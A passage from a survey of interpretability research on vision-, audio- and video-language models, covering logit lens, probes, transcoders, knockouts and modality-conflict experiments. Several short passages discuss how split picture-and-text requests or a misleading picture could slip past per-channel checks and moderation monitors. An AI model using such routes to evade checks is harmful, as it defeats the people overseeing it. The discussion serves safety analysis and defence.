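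Part of the shortfall probably comes from the lens, because the output matrix suits states used to predict a word, and LLaVA never has to predict a word from an image token. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), image patches in late layers decoded mostly to commas, articles and prepositions. After the researchers removed a direction common to text states, the same patches decoded to "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck".

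In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) instead compared image states with the states of words in context. They ran about three million image captions through each language model and stored the states of all the words at eight layers. Then they looked up the nearest stored states for each image patch. For instance, the state of a patch showing a tall building was close to that of "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories. GPT-5 judged whether any of the five nearest words fitted the picture. Across 15 models, at least one word fitted for 68% of image tokens, compared with 24% for the logit lens and 32% for a comparison with the input word vectors. The test was lenient because the word could describe something elsewhere in the picture, but this applied equally to all three methods. The logit lens's failure to find a sensible word is therefore poor evidence that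 a state is empty.

### Evidence the model fails to use

A model that calls a red traffic light green may never have recorded the colour, or may have recorded it and failed to use it. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often each happens in LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Using over 6,000 photographs, they asked the models about the colour, material or shape of an object. They applied the logit lens to the image tokens covering the object and scored each layer by the share of wrong values that ranked below the right one. For the red light, a layer that ranks "red" above "blue", "white" and "yellow" but below "green" scores 3/4. A probe then combined the scores from all layers, and a second probe checked whether the object itself was detectable.

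The evidence was readable in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. But a probe can see evidence that isn't there or overlook evidence that is. Veikherman and colleagues therefore also ran their probes on altered pictures, for example with the object blurred or highlighted, and derived bounds for the true share $\mu$ of errors in which the model had the evidence:

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{not found})}{P(\text{not found when obscured})} \;\le\; \mu \;\le\; \frac{P(\text{found})}{P(\text{found when highlighted})}$$

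All the probabilities refer to questions the model got wrong. Suppose the probe finds evidence in 80% of these errors. If it also finds evidence in 20% of the blurred pictures, the lower bound is 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 75%. If it finds evidence in 95% of the highlighted pictures, the upper bound is 0.80/0.95 = 84%. The lower bounds in the actual experiment were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. They depend on the assumption that the altered pictures give a cautious estimate of the probe's error rates.

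Veikherman and colleagues also made the models attend more to the object. This corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it had not, so the probe does seem to pick up something the model could use. The probe had an advantage over the model, though, because the researchers gave it the object's location, while the model has to find the object itself.

### Sparse features and circuit tracing

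Probes test for properties that the researcher has thought of in advance, whereas sparse dictionaries let the researcher look for recurring parts in the states themselves. A single number in a hidden state usually helps represent many unrelated concepts, so researchers train a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the state as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary of "features". They then work out what a feature stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

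*The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) did this for CLIP, the image-and-caption model that supplies LLaVA-1.5's encoder. It sorted the features by how strongly each responded to pictures and to captions. One picture-dominated feature responded to objects that were partly ocean blue, and one text-dominated feature to strong emotion. A feature for outdoor scenery responded to both. Most features fell into the mixed group, partly because it was defined to include everything within one standard deviation of the average. CLIP only matches pictures with captions, so the result doesn't show how a model that writes answers would use such features.

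Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes features in its Claude models that respond to the same thing in very different notations. One feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 is active on prose about eyes in several languages, on the eyes of a face made of keyboard characters (ASCII art), and on the matching circles in SVG, a code format for drawings. A circle activates the feature only after other code has established that the drawing is a face. Some features also affect what the model draws. When the researchers suppressed a "smile" feature in a Sonnet 4.5 base model, the model wrote code for a frowning face. Anthropic calls these features cross-modal, but all these inputs are text. No image encoder is involved, so the experiment doesn't show whether a photograph of an eye activates the same feature. Anthropic also asks readers to treat the note as preliminary.

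Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, did work with real pictures. They traced how features influence one another in Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model with 34 layers. For this they used transcoders, which are close relatives of sparse autoencoders. A transcoder imitates what a layer's feed-forward network does to its input $x$:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

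ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest. With 64 features for each of the 2,560 numbers in a state, the list has 163,840 entries per layer, of which only 48 can be active at one position. The effect of a feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is then

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much $t$ would rise for each unit of it. An activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contribute 2. All these effects together form an attribution graph, which people simplify by hand, grouping features that seem to do the same job. The simplified graph is called a circuit.

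The researchers gave the model a picture of Mars with the words "This is the planet", then suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated those they had found for Earth. The later features and the output changed to Earth. The Mars picture also activated visual features for a space shuttle, although it showed no shuttle. When the picture showed a hand with six fingers, generic hand features strongly activated the circuit for "five", while the features for "6" stayed about as weak as those for unrelated numbers. The model has circuits for counting things in an image, but here the usual association between hands and five was stronger.

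These case studies cover one model, rely on features that people labelled, and give no success rates for the interventions. The method also freezes the attention weights at their values for the given prompt so that the effects add up. It can therefore trace what passed from picture to text, but it can't explain why a text token attended to a particular part of the picture.

### Do pictures and words share a representation?

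How far refusals learned from text carry over to pictures depends on whether the two share a representation. Wu and colleagues proposed that models form a shared space in their middle layers, a "semantic hub" where inputs with the same meaning lie close together whatever their form. Their test compares an image $x$ with its own caption $c$ and an unrelated caption $c'$:

$$\mathrm{sim}(h_x, h_c) > \mathrm{sim}(h_x, h_{c'})$$

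LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B passed this test on average for 1,000 photographs, and the audio model SALMONN did the same for sounds and their labels. But the test is easy to pass. Suppose a picture of a dog has a similarity of 0.30 with a caption about the dog and 0.25 with one about a car, while two captions about dogs have a similarity of 0.90. The picture passes because 0.30 is higher than 0.25, yet it is still far from any text. A model can therefore have a hub in this sense and still have a large modality gap.

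Changing the states gave stronger evidence. Chameleon received images with two colours, and the researchers replaced the states of one colour's patches with a vector computed from the words for a new colour and the old one. With the best choice of starting layer, the model named both the new colour and the untouched one in more than 80% of 48 cases. The untouched colour was included to check that the inserted vector didn't just make the model say the new colour's name. The result suggests that later layers can process a vector built from words as if it were part of a picture, at least for four basic colours.

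Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, studied which components a model uses to perform a task. They built five tasks in matching picture and text versions, such as counting the bananas in a computer-generated image or in a list of words, and tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. Here a circuit is the smallest set of attention heads and individual neurons that keeps over 80% of the model's preference for the right answer when all other components receive values from a different prompt.

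The circuits for the two versions overlapped by only 18% on average, where 0% is the overlap of random sets and 100% means identical sets. There was almost no overlap at the positions of the picture or list, 12% at the question and 38% at the last token. Yet when the researchers swapped in the other version's components at the question and the last token, the circuit worked almost as well. When they did this at the positions of the picture or list, it worked no better than with random components. So the model seems to process the question in equivalent ways in both versions, but handles the picture differently from the list.

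Nikankin and colleagues also found that image states grow more similar to the matching text states from layer to layer, but slowly. By the time they are close, the question's tokens have already taken in most of the image information they use. To test whether this delay matters, they ran each picture twice, replacing early image states in the second run with later ones from the first. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average, closing about 32% of the gap between picture and text. They chose the best layers by trial, which may exaggerate the gain, but the same treatment of the text versions gave smaller gains in about 79% of cases.

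Researchers disagree about where in a model image and text representations converge. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) notes this disagreement and sides with those who place the convergence in the early layers. Much of the disagreement could come from how researchers compare the two. Nikankin and colleagues compared image and text states at the same layer. Krojer and colleagues allowed matches between layers and found that early image states already resemble text states, but mostly those from the middle of the model, roughly layers 8 to 16. An image state can therefore resemble text states from later layers and still match none at its own layer. Yang and colleagues used a stricter test, which required a single feature to respond to both the visual and the verbal form of a concept, and found such features only from about layer 20.

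None of these experiments used harmful requests. A late or partial match between image and text states would help explain why refusals learned from text carry over unevenly to images, but this is a guess until someone measures both the match and the refusals in the same model.

### When the question comes before the picture

When the question comes before the image, the image tokens can attend to it. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, found that this changes how the model represents the picture. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B drawings of coloured shapes, preceded by questions such as how many shapes were red. They then used a probe to predict, from an object's image tokens, whether the question was about that object. In Qwen2.5-VL, the probe's accuracy was near chance (50%) in the early layers and peaked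 in the middle to late ones. When the question was replaced by a plain description of the picture, a description of absent objects or no text, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer. The information must therefore come from the question, not from the drawing or the mere mention of shapes.

To find out whether the model uses this mark of relevance, the researchers took an object's state when the question was about it and subtracted its state when the question was about something else. They averaged this difference over many pictures to get a vector they could add to any object's state. When they added it to the state of a blue cross, a model asked to count green shapes counted the cross too and answered two instead of one. Such changes succeeded in about 60% of counting questions and nearly always in yes-or-no questions and questions about position. Random vectors of the same length did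 worse. The vectors also worked on photographs, and most worked on a different type of question from the one used to make them.

In later layers, the model also strengthened the attributes that mattered for the question. When Song and colleagues froze the relevant object's states from a given layer onward, the model became less confident in the right answer. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with added vectors, because freezing also stops every other change at those positions.

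When the question comes before the image, a check on the image tokens could in principle reveal which part of the picture the user is asking about, but Song and colleagues tested this only with harmless questions.

### Dividing information between picture and question

Partial information decomposition puts numbers on how much the picture and the question each tell us about the answer. It starts from mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, which measures in bits how much knowing $X$ reduces our uncertainty about $Y$. One bit settles a yes-or-no question with even odds. For a picture state $V$, a question state $L$ and an answer $Y$, the decomposition is

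$$I(V,L;Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S$$

$R$ is redundant information, which either source provides on its own. $U_V$ is available only from the image and $U_L$ only from the language. $S$, the synergy, is available only from the two together. No part can be negative, and the parts must satisfy $I(V;Y) = R + U_V$ and $I(L;Y) = R + U_L$.

Suppose a picture shows a cat or a dog with equal probability, and the word next to it is "cat" or "dog", chosen independently. The model has to classify whether the word matches the picture.

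| Picture | Word | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| cat | "cat" | yes |
| cat | "dog" | no |
| dog | "cat" | no |
| dog | "dog" | yes |

Someone who sees only the picture of a cat still faces even odds, so $I(V;Y) = 0$. The same is true of someone who sees only the word, so $I(L;Y) = 0$. The redundant information $R$ and the unique information $U_V$ and $U_L$ are therefore all zero. The picture and word together determine the answer, so $I(V,L;Y) = 1$ bit, all of it synergy. A request that an attacker splits between a harmless picture and a harmless sentence has the same structure, so checking the two channels separately misses it.

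In the matching task, the image tokens initially hold the animal and the question's tokens hold the word. In a middle layer, the question's tokens attend to the image tokens, and the model computes whether the word matches the picture. The question's tokens now hold the answer, so $I(L;Y) = 1$. The image tokens are unchanged and still give no information about the answer on their own. The bit of synergy has become a bit of language-only information, although nothing from the picture has been lost. "Language-only" refers to where the information is held, even when some of it came from the picture.

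Vision-only information, $U_V$, can also fall to zero without the image tokens losing any information. Suppose the question is always "Which animal is this?" At first, the picture provides one bit that the question lacks, so $U_V = 1$. Once the model has copied the animal's identity into the question's tokens, both sources provide that bit, so it becomes redundant and $U_V$ falls to zero.

### Does the visual information disappear?

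*How Vision Becomes Language* (Wu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) estimated the four parts at every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, using six types of question about photographs, with at least 900 correctly answered examples of each. Vision-only information was highest in the first layers and then fell. Language-only information rose sharply from about layer 19 of 32 and made up about 82% of the total at the end, when vision-only information made up about 6%. The researchers conclude that the model translates the picture into the representation of the question and does most of its late reasoning there.

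The size of the synergy is less clear. The abstract gives it as below 2%, but the final-layer figures for LLaVA-1.5 average 1.28 of 22.28 bits, or about 6%, and are at least 2% on all six tasks.

To test the translation idea, the researchers used attention knockout to stop the question's tokens in LLaVA-1.6 from attending to the image tokens at every layer. They predicted that vision-only information, synergy and the total would all rise, because the visual information would be stuck in the image tokens and the model would have to work around the block. For questions about how two objects relate, vision-only information rose from 0.72 to 0.85 bits, synergy from 0.85 to 1.07, and the total from 23.20 to 25.20. All three also rose for logical questions, but at least one did not in each of the other four tasks.

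Even the relation questions raise a problem, because language-only information also rose, from 21.48 to 23.14 bits, when the question's tokens could no longer access the picture. If much of that information had come from the picture by this route, it should have fallen. Wu, Zhang and Zhou attribute the rise to compensation in the late layers. Much of the language-only information may instead reflect the wording of the question.

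The estimates also depend on heavy compression. The researchers first average all image tokens into one vector and all question tokens into another. A small object covers only a few patches, so the average can hide it even if its own tokens record it clearly. They then keep only the main directions of variation and transform the result to roughly follow a bell curve, for which the formulas are simple. They report the same broad trends with other ways of averaging and other amounts of compression. The two models also agree closely, which is not surprising because both are LLaVA variants with the same type of encoder.

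The bit values can't be taken literally, as the researchers themselves warn. Even if 1,000 questions all had different answers, the answer would carry only about 10 bits, while the totals for LLaVA-1.5 run from about 14 to 32. The appendix instead uses the model's score for the correct answer as the target, a continuous quantity with no such limit. There is also a problem with the rule for redundancy:

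$$R = \min\{I(V;Y),\, I(L;Y)\}$$

If the picture provides 2 bits and the question 5, then $R = 2$, $U_V = 0$ and $U_L = 3$. This rule always makes at least one of the two "only" terms zero, so a single estimate can't produce both values in the published table for choosing an object's category, which lists 5.31 vision-only and 15.40 language-only bits.

The method may also miss synergy of the kind in the matching task. If +1 stands for a cat and −1 for a dog, in both picture and word, and the answer is +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, then the answer is the product of the picture and word values. It has no correlation with either value or with any weighted sum of them, so a formula that uses only correlations gives zero where the true synergy is one bit. The transformation doesn't obviously fix this, because the researchers fit it separately to picture and answer and to question and answer,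 and neither pair contains any relationship. Low synergy in these results is therefore weak evidence that the model does little joint computation. There is better evidence that visual information moves into the question's tokens, since Zhang and colleagues also found that transfer in the lower and middle layers of LLaVA models, using knockouts.

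## Tracing sound through models that hear

Knockouts, patching and the logit lens work on audio tokens as they do on image tokens, and the results are broadly similar. The path that information takes from a sound to the answer depends on the task, and a model can hold information about a sound that never reaches its answer. With video, a model can guess from a picture of a dog that there is barking, so a correct description of the soundtrack is weak evidence that the model used the recording.

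### From the recording to the answer

*Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (Chen, Huang and Lee, 2026) investigates the depth at which text tokens take up information from a sound. It tests five models that take sound and text and answer in text. Each model had to name an animal, an emotion, or a speaker's gender or language from options listed in the prompt. The researchers ran the model on the real recording and on silence, then patched the silent run by copying in the states of all the text tokens at one layer from the run on the recording. Their recovery rate works like Salazar and colleagues' restoration score, with 1 meaning that the patch fully restored the probability of the correct answer.

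The three model families differed a lot in how recovery changed with depth. In the DeSTA models, it rose gradually and levelled off after about layer 15. In Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, it stayed near zero until about layer 18 and then rose sharply. In Voxtral, it peaked much earlier, at least for emotion and gender. A monitor that reads the text tokens at a layer chosen for Voxtral could therefore find nothing about the sound in Qwen2-Audio.

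Patching one text token at a time had the largest effect at the last token, which the researchers call a bottleneck. This is partly true by construction, because the model computes the first word of its answer from this token. Overwriting it just before the output must therefore restore the answer, whatever route the information took. The smaller effect at the words that name the options, such as the animals, is more informative. It appeared in the middle layers and suggests that these words receive the matching information from the sound. As in Salazar and colleagues' noise experiment, though, the patches show that the text states contain enough information to answer, but don't establish that the model normally relies on them.

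In *Direct or Mediated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether the route depends on the task by running knockouts on four newer audio models, five layers at a time. Transcription generally degraded most when they blocked the answer's tokens from attending to the audio tokens. Question answering degraded more when they blocked the prompt's tokens from the audio, or the answer's tokens from the prompt. So sound also has both a direct and a text-mediated pathway, and transcription depends more on the direct one. A likely reason is that each word of a transcript belongs to a different moment of the recording, and the few tokens of a prompt can hardly store all of them. The division isn't strict, since blocking the answer from the prompt also markedly damaged transcription in Step-Audio-R1.

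The same researchers joined two recordings end to end and asked the models which two sounds occurred, in what order, and in which half. The models could still transcribe two joined sentences almost perfectly, but three of the four became much worse at answering questions. The table gives their results for music genres. The last column shows how well a probe could identify each clip's genre from the prompt's tokens, in the layer where it worked best.

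| Model | Word errors in transcripts, one clip / two | Genre questions, one clip | Genre questions, two clips | Probe, two clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-Next | 1.7% / 1.9% | 93.8% | 35.3% | 90.1% |
| MiMo-Audio | 3.2% / 4.5% | 85.2% | 45.0% | 80.1% |
| Step-Audio-R1 | 2.2% / 3.1% | 87.8% | 40.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 1.4% / 1.5% | 96.0% | 82.7% | 79.6% |

In Audio-Flamingo-Next, a probe could read the genres from the prompt's tokens even though the model got most of the questions wrong. The probe's task is slightly easier, because it names one genre at a time and many questions need both. But if its errors on the two clips were independent, it would still get both right about 81% of the time (0.901²). Qwen3-Omni did better than its own probe, so a probe can also miss information that the model uses. The researchers ran their knockouts on ordinary single recordings, which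 the models handle well, so it is still unknown where the failed answers go wrong.

### A text-like stage in the middle

Some speech models produce speech as well as take it in. They represent speech as codes, as Chameleon does with images, and developers train them on interleaved sequences, which switch between these codes and written words mid-sentence. The models learn only to predict the next token and are never explicitly trained to transcribe speech.

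Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, found that such models partly transcribe speech anyway. They applied the logit lens to the speech positions of a model built on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The lens gave mostly speech codes in layers 0 to 2, mostly text from about layer 2 to layer 25, and mostly speech codes again in layers 26 to 28. The text vocabulary is much larger than the list of codes, which alone could produce this pattern, but the pattern remained when the researchers counted only the 200 highest-ranked entries.

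The text often matched what the speaker was saying. In short synthetic sentences such as "The capital of France is ...", the right word was among the lens's top ten in 62% of cases, in at least one layer and at some point while the speaker was saying it. For natural speech the figure was 72%, and trained probes reached 88% to 89%. Random words of similar frequency did far worse, although accepting any layer and any moment gives every word many chances to appear. Words also built up over time, so "kingdom" first appeared as "king". Some came out wrong, such as "lime" as "line". After a spoken "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the lens showed "London", a word the speaker had not said.

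Sternberg and colleagues trained variants of the model to find out where this comes from. The lens recovered 49% of the words when the variant started from a pretrained language model and a third of its training tokens were interleaved data. It recovered 4% without interleaving, and 2% with interleaving but no text pretraining. A variant with five sixths interleaved data recovered only 3%, so more interleaving is not always better. Across models, recovery correlated with accuracy on simple spoken facts (rank correlation 0.70). They stress that this does not show that the models use the hidden transcript, as a better-trained model could simply be better at both.

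A text-like stage would help safety if refusals learned from writing also acted on it, but nobody tested refusals here. Transcription errors at that stage might then keep a spoken request from triggering the refusal that its written form does.

### What the sound conveys beyond the words

A transcript leaves out the tone of voice, the speaker's likely role and every sound that isn't speech. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, looked for this information in Qwen3-Omni, a 30-billion-parameter open model whose language part has 48 layers. They applied the logit lens to the audio tokens in layers 17 to 38 and recorded which of four possible answers ranked highest. To check that the result came from the sound, they changed the recording but not the text. The right answer ranked highest for 40.0% of questions with the real clip, 32.2% with another clip of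 the same kind, and 21.8% with silence. Guessing would give 25%.

In the earlier layers, the lens did almost as well on silence as on the real clip (38% against 41%). The audio tokens come before the question and can't contain information about the answer options, so the lens probably just favours some answer words whatever it is applied to. Anyone who reads words out of hidden states needs a control like this one.

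Fan and colleagues then gave the model each clip both as sound and as a caption the model had written. The captions left out emotion. Over 1,000 clips, the model was 7.6 percentage points more accurate with the sound than with the caption, and for non-speech sounds the gap was 11.1 points. For one roar, the audio tokens decoded to "lion" and the model answered correctly, but from the caption it answered "wolf". A sarcastic voice produced "frustration", a word that was in neither the prompt nor the caption. This kind of information could let the tone of a spoken request influence whether a model refuses it. When the sound carried only words, as in spoken trivia questions, the model did at least as well with the written version.

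A small patching experiment suggests that the model uses the concepts the lens finds. It covered ten clips for which the model answered correctly with the sound and wrongly without it. Copying the real audio states into the silent run restored the correct answer for all ten clips in the early layers and for nine in the middle layers, but for none in roughly the last fifth of the model. By then the text tokens already contain the information they need from the audio. Fan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative, and only 4% to 30% of audio positions carried a readable concept.

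### Swapping the soundtrack

When picture and sound agree, it is hard to tell which one a model used. Selvakumar and colleagues therefore took 500 short YouTube clips and, in half of them, replaced the soundtrack with one whose written description was as unlike the picture as possible. For example, a clip of a bird on a wire was given the sounds of a man talking and running water. They asked Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small open model from 2025, to describe each clip's picture and sound. A second language model compared each caption with a human description of the sounds and scored it between 0 and 1. Its scores agreed well with those of two people who rated 200 captions (rank correlation 0.82).

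Average fidelity to the sound was 60% for the original clips and 23% for the swapped ones, a relative fall of about 62% (the paper's summary says "up to 56%"). The models also described sounds that matched the picture but were not in the audio. When VideoLLaMA 2.1, one of the other models tested, was given a video of a dog chasing a chicken with the sound of typing, it described barking.

Selvakumar and colleagues next found that in layers 0 to 5, 40% to 50% of the caption tokens' attention went to the audio tokens. After that the share dropped to almost nothing, while attention to the video rose to between 20% and 40% in layers 15 to 30. Yet the audio tokens still encoded the sounds. When the researchers decoded each audio token with the logit lens and gave the resulting words to the judge, the score was 61.4%. MiniCPM-o 2.6 scored 75.4% on its decoded words and 22.1% on its captions for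 swapped clips. VideoLLaMA 2.1 scored 59.9% and 34.1%.

The final experiment blocked the caption's tokens from attending to either the audio or the video, nine layers at a time, while the model was asked only what it heard. On the swapped clips, blocking the audio in the last layers cut fidelity by up to half. Blocking the video in the same layers raised it by roughly half, though the gain was smaller in MiniCPM-o. With the video blocked, VideoLLaMA reported the typing correctly and even said that the video showed a person at a keyboard. Blocking the audio had no effect on descriptions of the picture.

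### How much the experiment proves

Selvakumar and colleagues conclude that the model detects the sound, but that vision suppresses it on the way to the answer. Their evidence for the first claim is largely the gap between 61.4% and 23%, but the two figures are scored differently. In an example from the judge's instructions for captions, the real sounds are drilling, music and a man speaking. The caption mentions the drill but adds birds, rustling and a sigh, and it gets 0.25, partly because of the invented sounds. For the decoded words, the judge measures only how many of the real sounds appear among them, so wrong words don't lower the score and a long list of guesses can do well. Scoring the same words against another clip's soundtrack would show how well guesses alone can do, much as Fan and colleagues did when they swapped the recording.

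The knockouts are better evidence that the audio information survives, because the model itself gave better answers once it couldn't attend to the video. It is less certain that vision "suppresses" the sound. Blocking the video removes the misleading evidence and automatically shifts attention to everything else, including the audio, so the caption would improve even if the model merely weighed the two inputs against each other and usually favoured the video.

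In *From Senses to Decisions*, a study of the same 3-billion-parameter model, Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) dispute the claim about deep layers. They saw attention to the video jump at layer 31 of 36, but most of it went to a few "attention sinks", tokens that attract attention regardless of what they contain. When they blocked all text from attending to video and audio from layer 31 on, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about people speaking in videos barely changed, from 42.2% to 42.5%. Blocking attention in earlier layers showed that information from the sound and picture enters the question's tokens in the middle layers and reaches the last token from there. Audio contributed more when the question required someone's exact words.

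This undermines the evidence from the attention curves, but not necessarily the evidence from the knockouts, where blocking the deep layers changed the captions. The difference may come from the tasks. Suharitdamrong and colleagues had the model produce a single letter, whereas a caption has many words, and the model can draw on the recording as it writes each one. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found the same contrast between questions and transcripts, and Kaduri and colleagues found that picture descriptions take small details directly from the image patches. Suharitdamrong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and they did not test swapped soundtracks.

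Selvakumar and colleagues could read meaningful sound words only in the last five layers, 31 to 35, where blocking the audio made no difference to the multiple-choice answers. If blocking it there makes no difference to captions either, the readable words are a by-product, and the model takes its information about the sound from earlier states that the logit lens can't decode.

Larger models also favour vision. In *Beyond Text-Dominance*, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a sentence, a picture and a sound, each about a different thing, and asked what the example was mainly about. Every model chose the sound in less than 21% of 1,000 cases, and most did so in 10% or fewer. Eight of the ten, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the picture more than half the time. But that question has no right answer, and a person might also choose the picture. Selvakumar and colleagues' test is stricter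 because its questions are explicitly about the sound.

### Written text against sound

Audio models also often follow written text when it contradicts a recording. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) tested four models on such conflicts. All four followed the text at least some of the time, and did so far more often than when a transcript replaced the recording. Poor audio recognition can't explain this, because the models answered 77% to 97% of questions correctly from the recording alone.

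Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, looked for the components that determine which source a model follows when a recording and a text conflict. In one example, the recording says that open stations appear in normal font on a map, and the text says closed stations do. The researchers identified the attention heads and neurons that matter most for reading each source, then disabled them by replacing their outputs with average values. With the text components disabled, Qwen2-Audio followed the recording in 82% of such cases instead of 33%, so the information from the recording was intact.

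Cho and colleagues also describe active suppression, but the model had only two options, one from each source, so weakening one source would make the model more likely to choose the other even without a suppression mechanism. The order of the inputs also mattered. Qwen2-Audio followed the text about 70% of the time when the text came last, and about half the time when the recording came last. Ultravox, the other model, followed the text more often than the recording in either order.

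Copying later audio states back into earlier layers increased the sound's influence on answers without disabling any part of the model. It raised the share of answers that followed the recording from 30% to 46% in Qwen2-Audio and from 41% to 48% in Ultravox, averaged over eight languages.

### Where the preference for vision may come from

Many models that handle sound and video start out as vision-language models, or learn mostly from visual examples. Selvakumar and colleagues suspect that this training causes the preference for vision. To test this, they had Qwen2.5-Omni describe the sounds in a video and gave the same prompt and video, without sound, to its vision-language relative, Qwen2.5-VL. At each step they compared the two models' predictions for the next token. Of the tokens that described sounds, 66% were Qwen2.5-VL's top prediction and another 19% were its second or third. The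 result was similar for InternOmni, which builds directly on the vision-language model InternVL, with 71% of these tokens matching InternVL's top prediction.

These numbers compare the models' outputs, not how they were trained, and the method makes agreement likely. At every step, the vision-language model also received the words the other model had already written. After "the sound of a helicopter", it doesn't need audio to predict "flying". Half of the clips had their original soundtrack, and in those the picture is a good guide to the sound. A model that used the audio properly would therefore often write the same words. The results fit an inherited bias, but they also fit one that arose later, when developers added sound with too few examples in which it didn't match the picture.

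Changing the training tests this more directly. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Speaks for Sound*, edited videos by shifting the soundtrack in time, muting it or swapping it, and trained a model to favour answers that matched the actual audio. With 10,000 examples, the best version improved by an average of 28 percentage points across the three kinds of edit, and did no worse on ordinary video questions. So the architecture doesn't make the preference unavoidable. The result makes it more plausible that the original training caused the preference, but doesn't prove it.

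When sound and text conflict, training the language model may do more to reduce reliance on the text than training only the projector for sound. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* reports that fine-tuning the language model on conflicting examples reduced the rate at which it followed the text by 23.9%, while training only the projector raised it by 26.5%. This suggests that the language model determines how much each source counts. It is not yet known whether the same is true when sound conflicts with video.

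Tests in which sound and video don't strongly conflict can miss models' tendency to invent sounds from what they see. *AVHBench* (2024), an early benchmark for these errors, found that audio-visual models were prone to them. But when Selvakumar and colleagues examined its questions about invented sounds, models scored 75.6% with the video and 73.0% without it, so the video was hardly misleading them.

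### When one channel silences another

If a picture can keep a sound out of a model's answer, the model's description of a video is a poor check on its soundtrack. A moderation system that asks one model to summarise a clip could miss speech because the picture suggests something else. The experiments used no harmful material, and the swapped soundtracks were mainly non-speech sounds, so it is unknown how often this would happen with spoken instructions. Checking the audio separately is a simple precaution, since models do well on recordings alone, but it would miss a request whose meaning depends on picture and sound together.

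The same weakness can remove information that should make a model more careful. Selvakumar and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must respond to an ambulance siren before the ambulance is in view. A spoken warning or refusal of consent in a video could be lost in the same way, and an attacker who controls the picture or the accompanying text would not need to alter the audio.

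A defender can't assume that a spoken instruction has no effect just because the model's answer doesn't mention it. The audio states still hold much of the information about a sound that the answer leaves out, and a different question or a change in the other channel can bring it back. Reading the audio states directly might reveal the instruction, but an attacker could use the same access. Cho and colleagues warn that someone who can manipulate a model's internal states could use methods like theirs to suppress a chosen channel.

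## Giving a model an image and a text that disagree

Researchers can make a picture and a text disagree, as others did with swapped soundtracks, and check which source the answer follows. Three quite different experiments go by the name of modality conflict:

- The question contains a false premise. A user shows a photograph of a surfing dog and asks what colour the ball is, although there is no ball.
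- The prompt includes a false caption. The picture shows a dog, the caption says it is a cat, and the question asks about one of the two.
- The picture contradicts what the model learned in training. It shows a blue strawberry, and nothing in the prompt's text is false.

The results depend on what the picture conflicts with. Models often accept a false premise even when the picture contradicts it. When a picture and a caption disagree, models do not reliably favour either. Models usually follow the picture when it contradicts what they learned in training. A general claim that models favour text over images, or the reverse, often holds for only one of these set-ups.

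### False premises

In *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a test called MMMC from photographs and existing questions about them. A language model rewrote each question so that it no longer fitted the picture, and people checked the results. The rewritten question could be wrong about which objects were present, about an attribute (a red apple when the apple is green) or about a relation (a cat on the table when it is on the floor). A good answer points out the mistake, and an answer that accepts the false premise counts as a hallucination.

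All six models, which date from 2023 and 2024, hallucinated on more than 40% of the test questions, and GPT-4o did so on 57% to 59%. Telling the model to check the picture first cut Qwen2-VL-7B's rate from 48% to 37% but raised the 2-billion-parameter version's from 41% to 60%. Reinforcement learning worked better, cutting LLaVA-NeXT's rate from 67% to 31%. But the training was unstable, and the older InstructBLIP lost about three quarters of its score on two ordinary benchmarks.

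Newer models do better on missing objects than on the other kinds of false premise. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* that Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed 29% of false premises about objects, 55% about attributes and 57% about relations.

### Heads that drive the error and heads that resist it

Jiang and colleagues wanted to know which attention heads cause these errors. They ran each model on the same picture twice, once with the misleading question and once with a neutral one. Then they repeated the misleading run, but replaced the output of a single head with its output from the neutral run. They call this path patching. (Elsewhere the name often means a finer method, in which the replaced output reaches only chosen later components.)

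To measure the effect, they compared the probabilities of two one-token answers, the object that the premise suggests, $y_h$, and the correct object, $y_f$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \log p(y_h \mid x) - \log p(y_f \mid x)$$

The score of a head is the average drop in $\mathcal{L}$ when its output is replaced:

$$I_{\text{head}} = \text{mean}\big[\mathcal{L}(x_{\text{misleading}}) - \mathcal{L}(x_{\text{misleading, head replaced}})\big]$$

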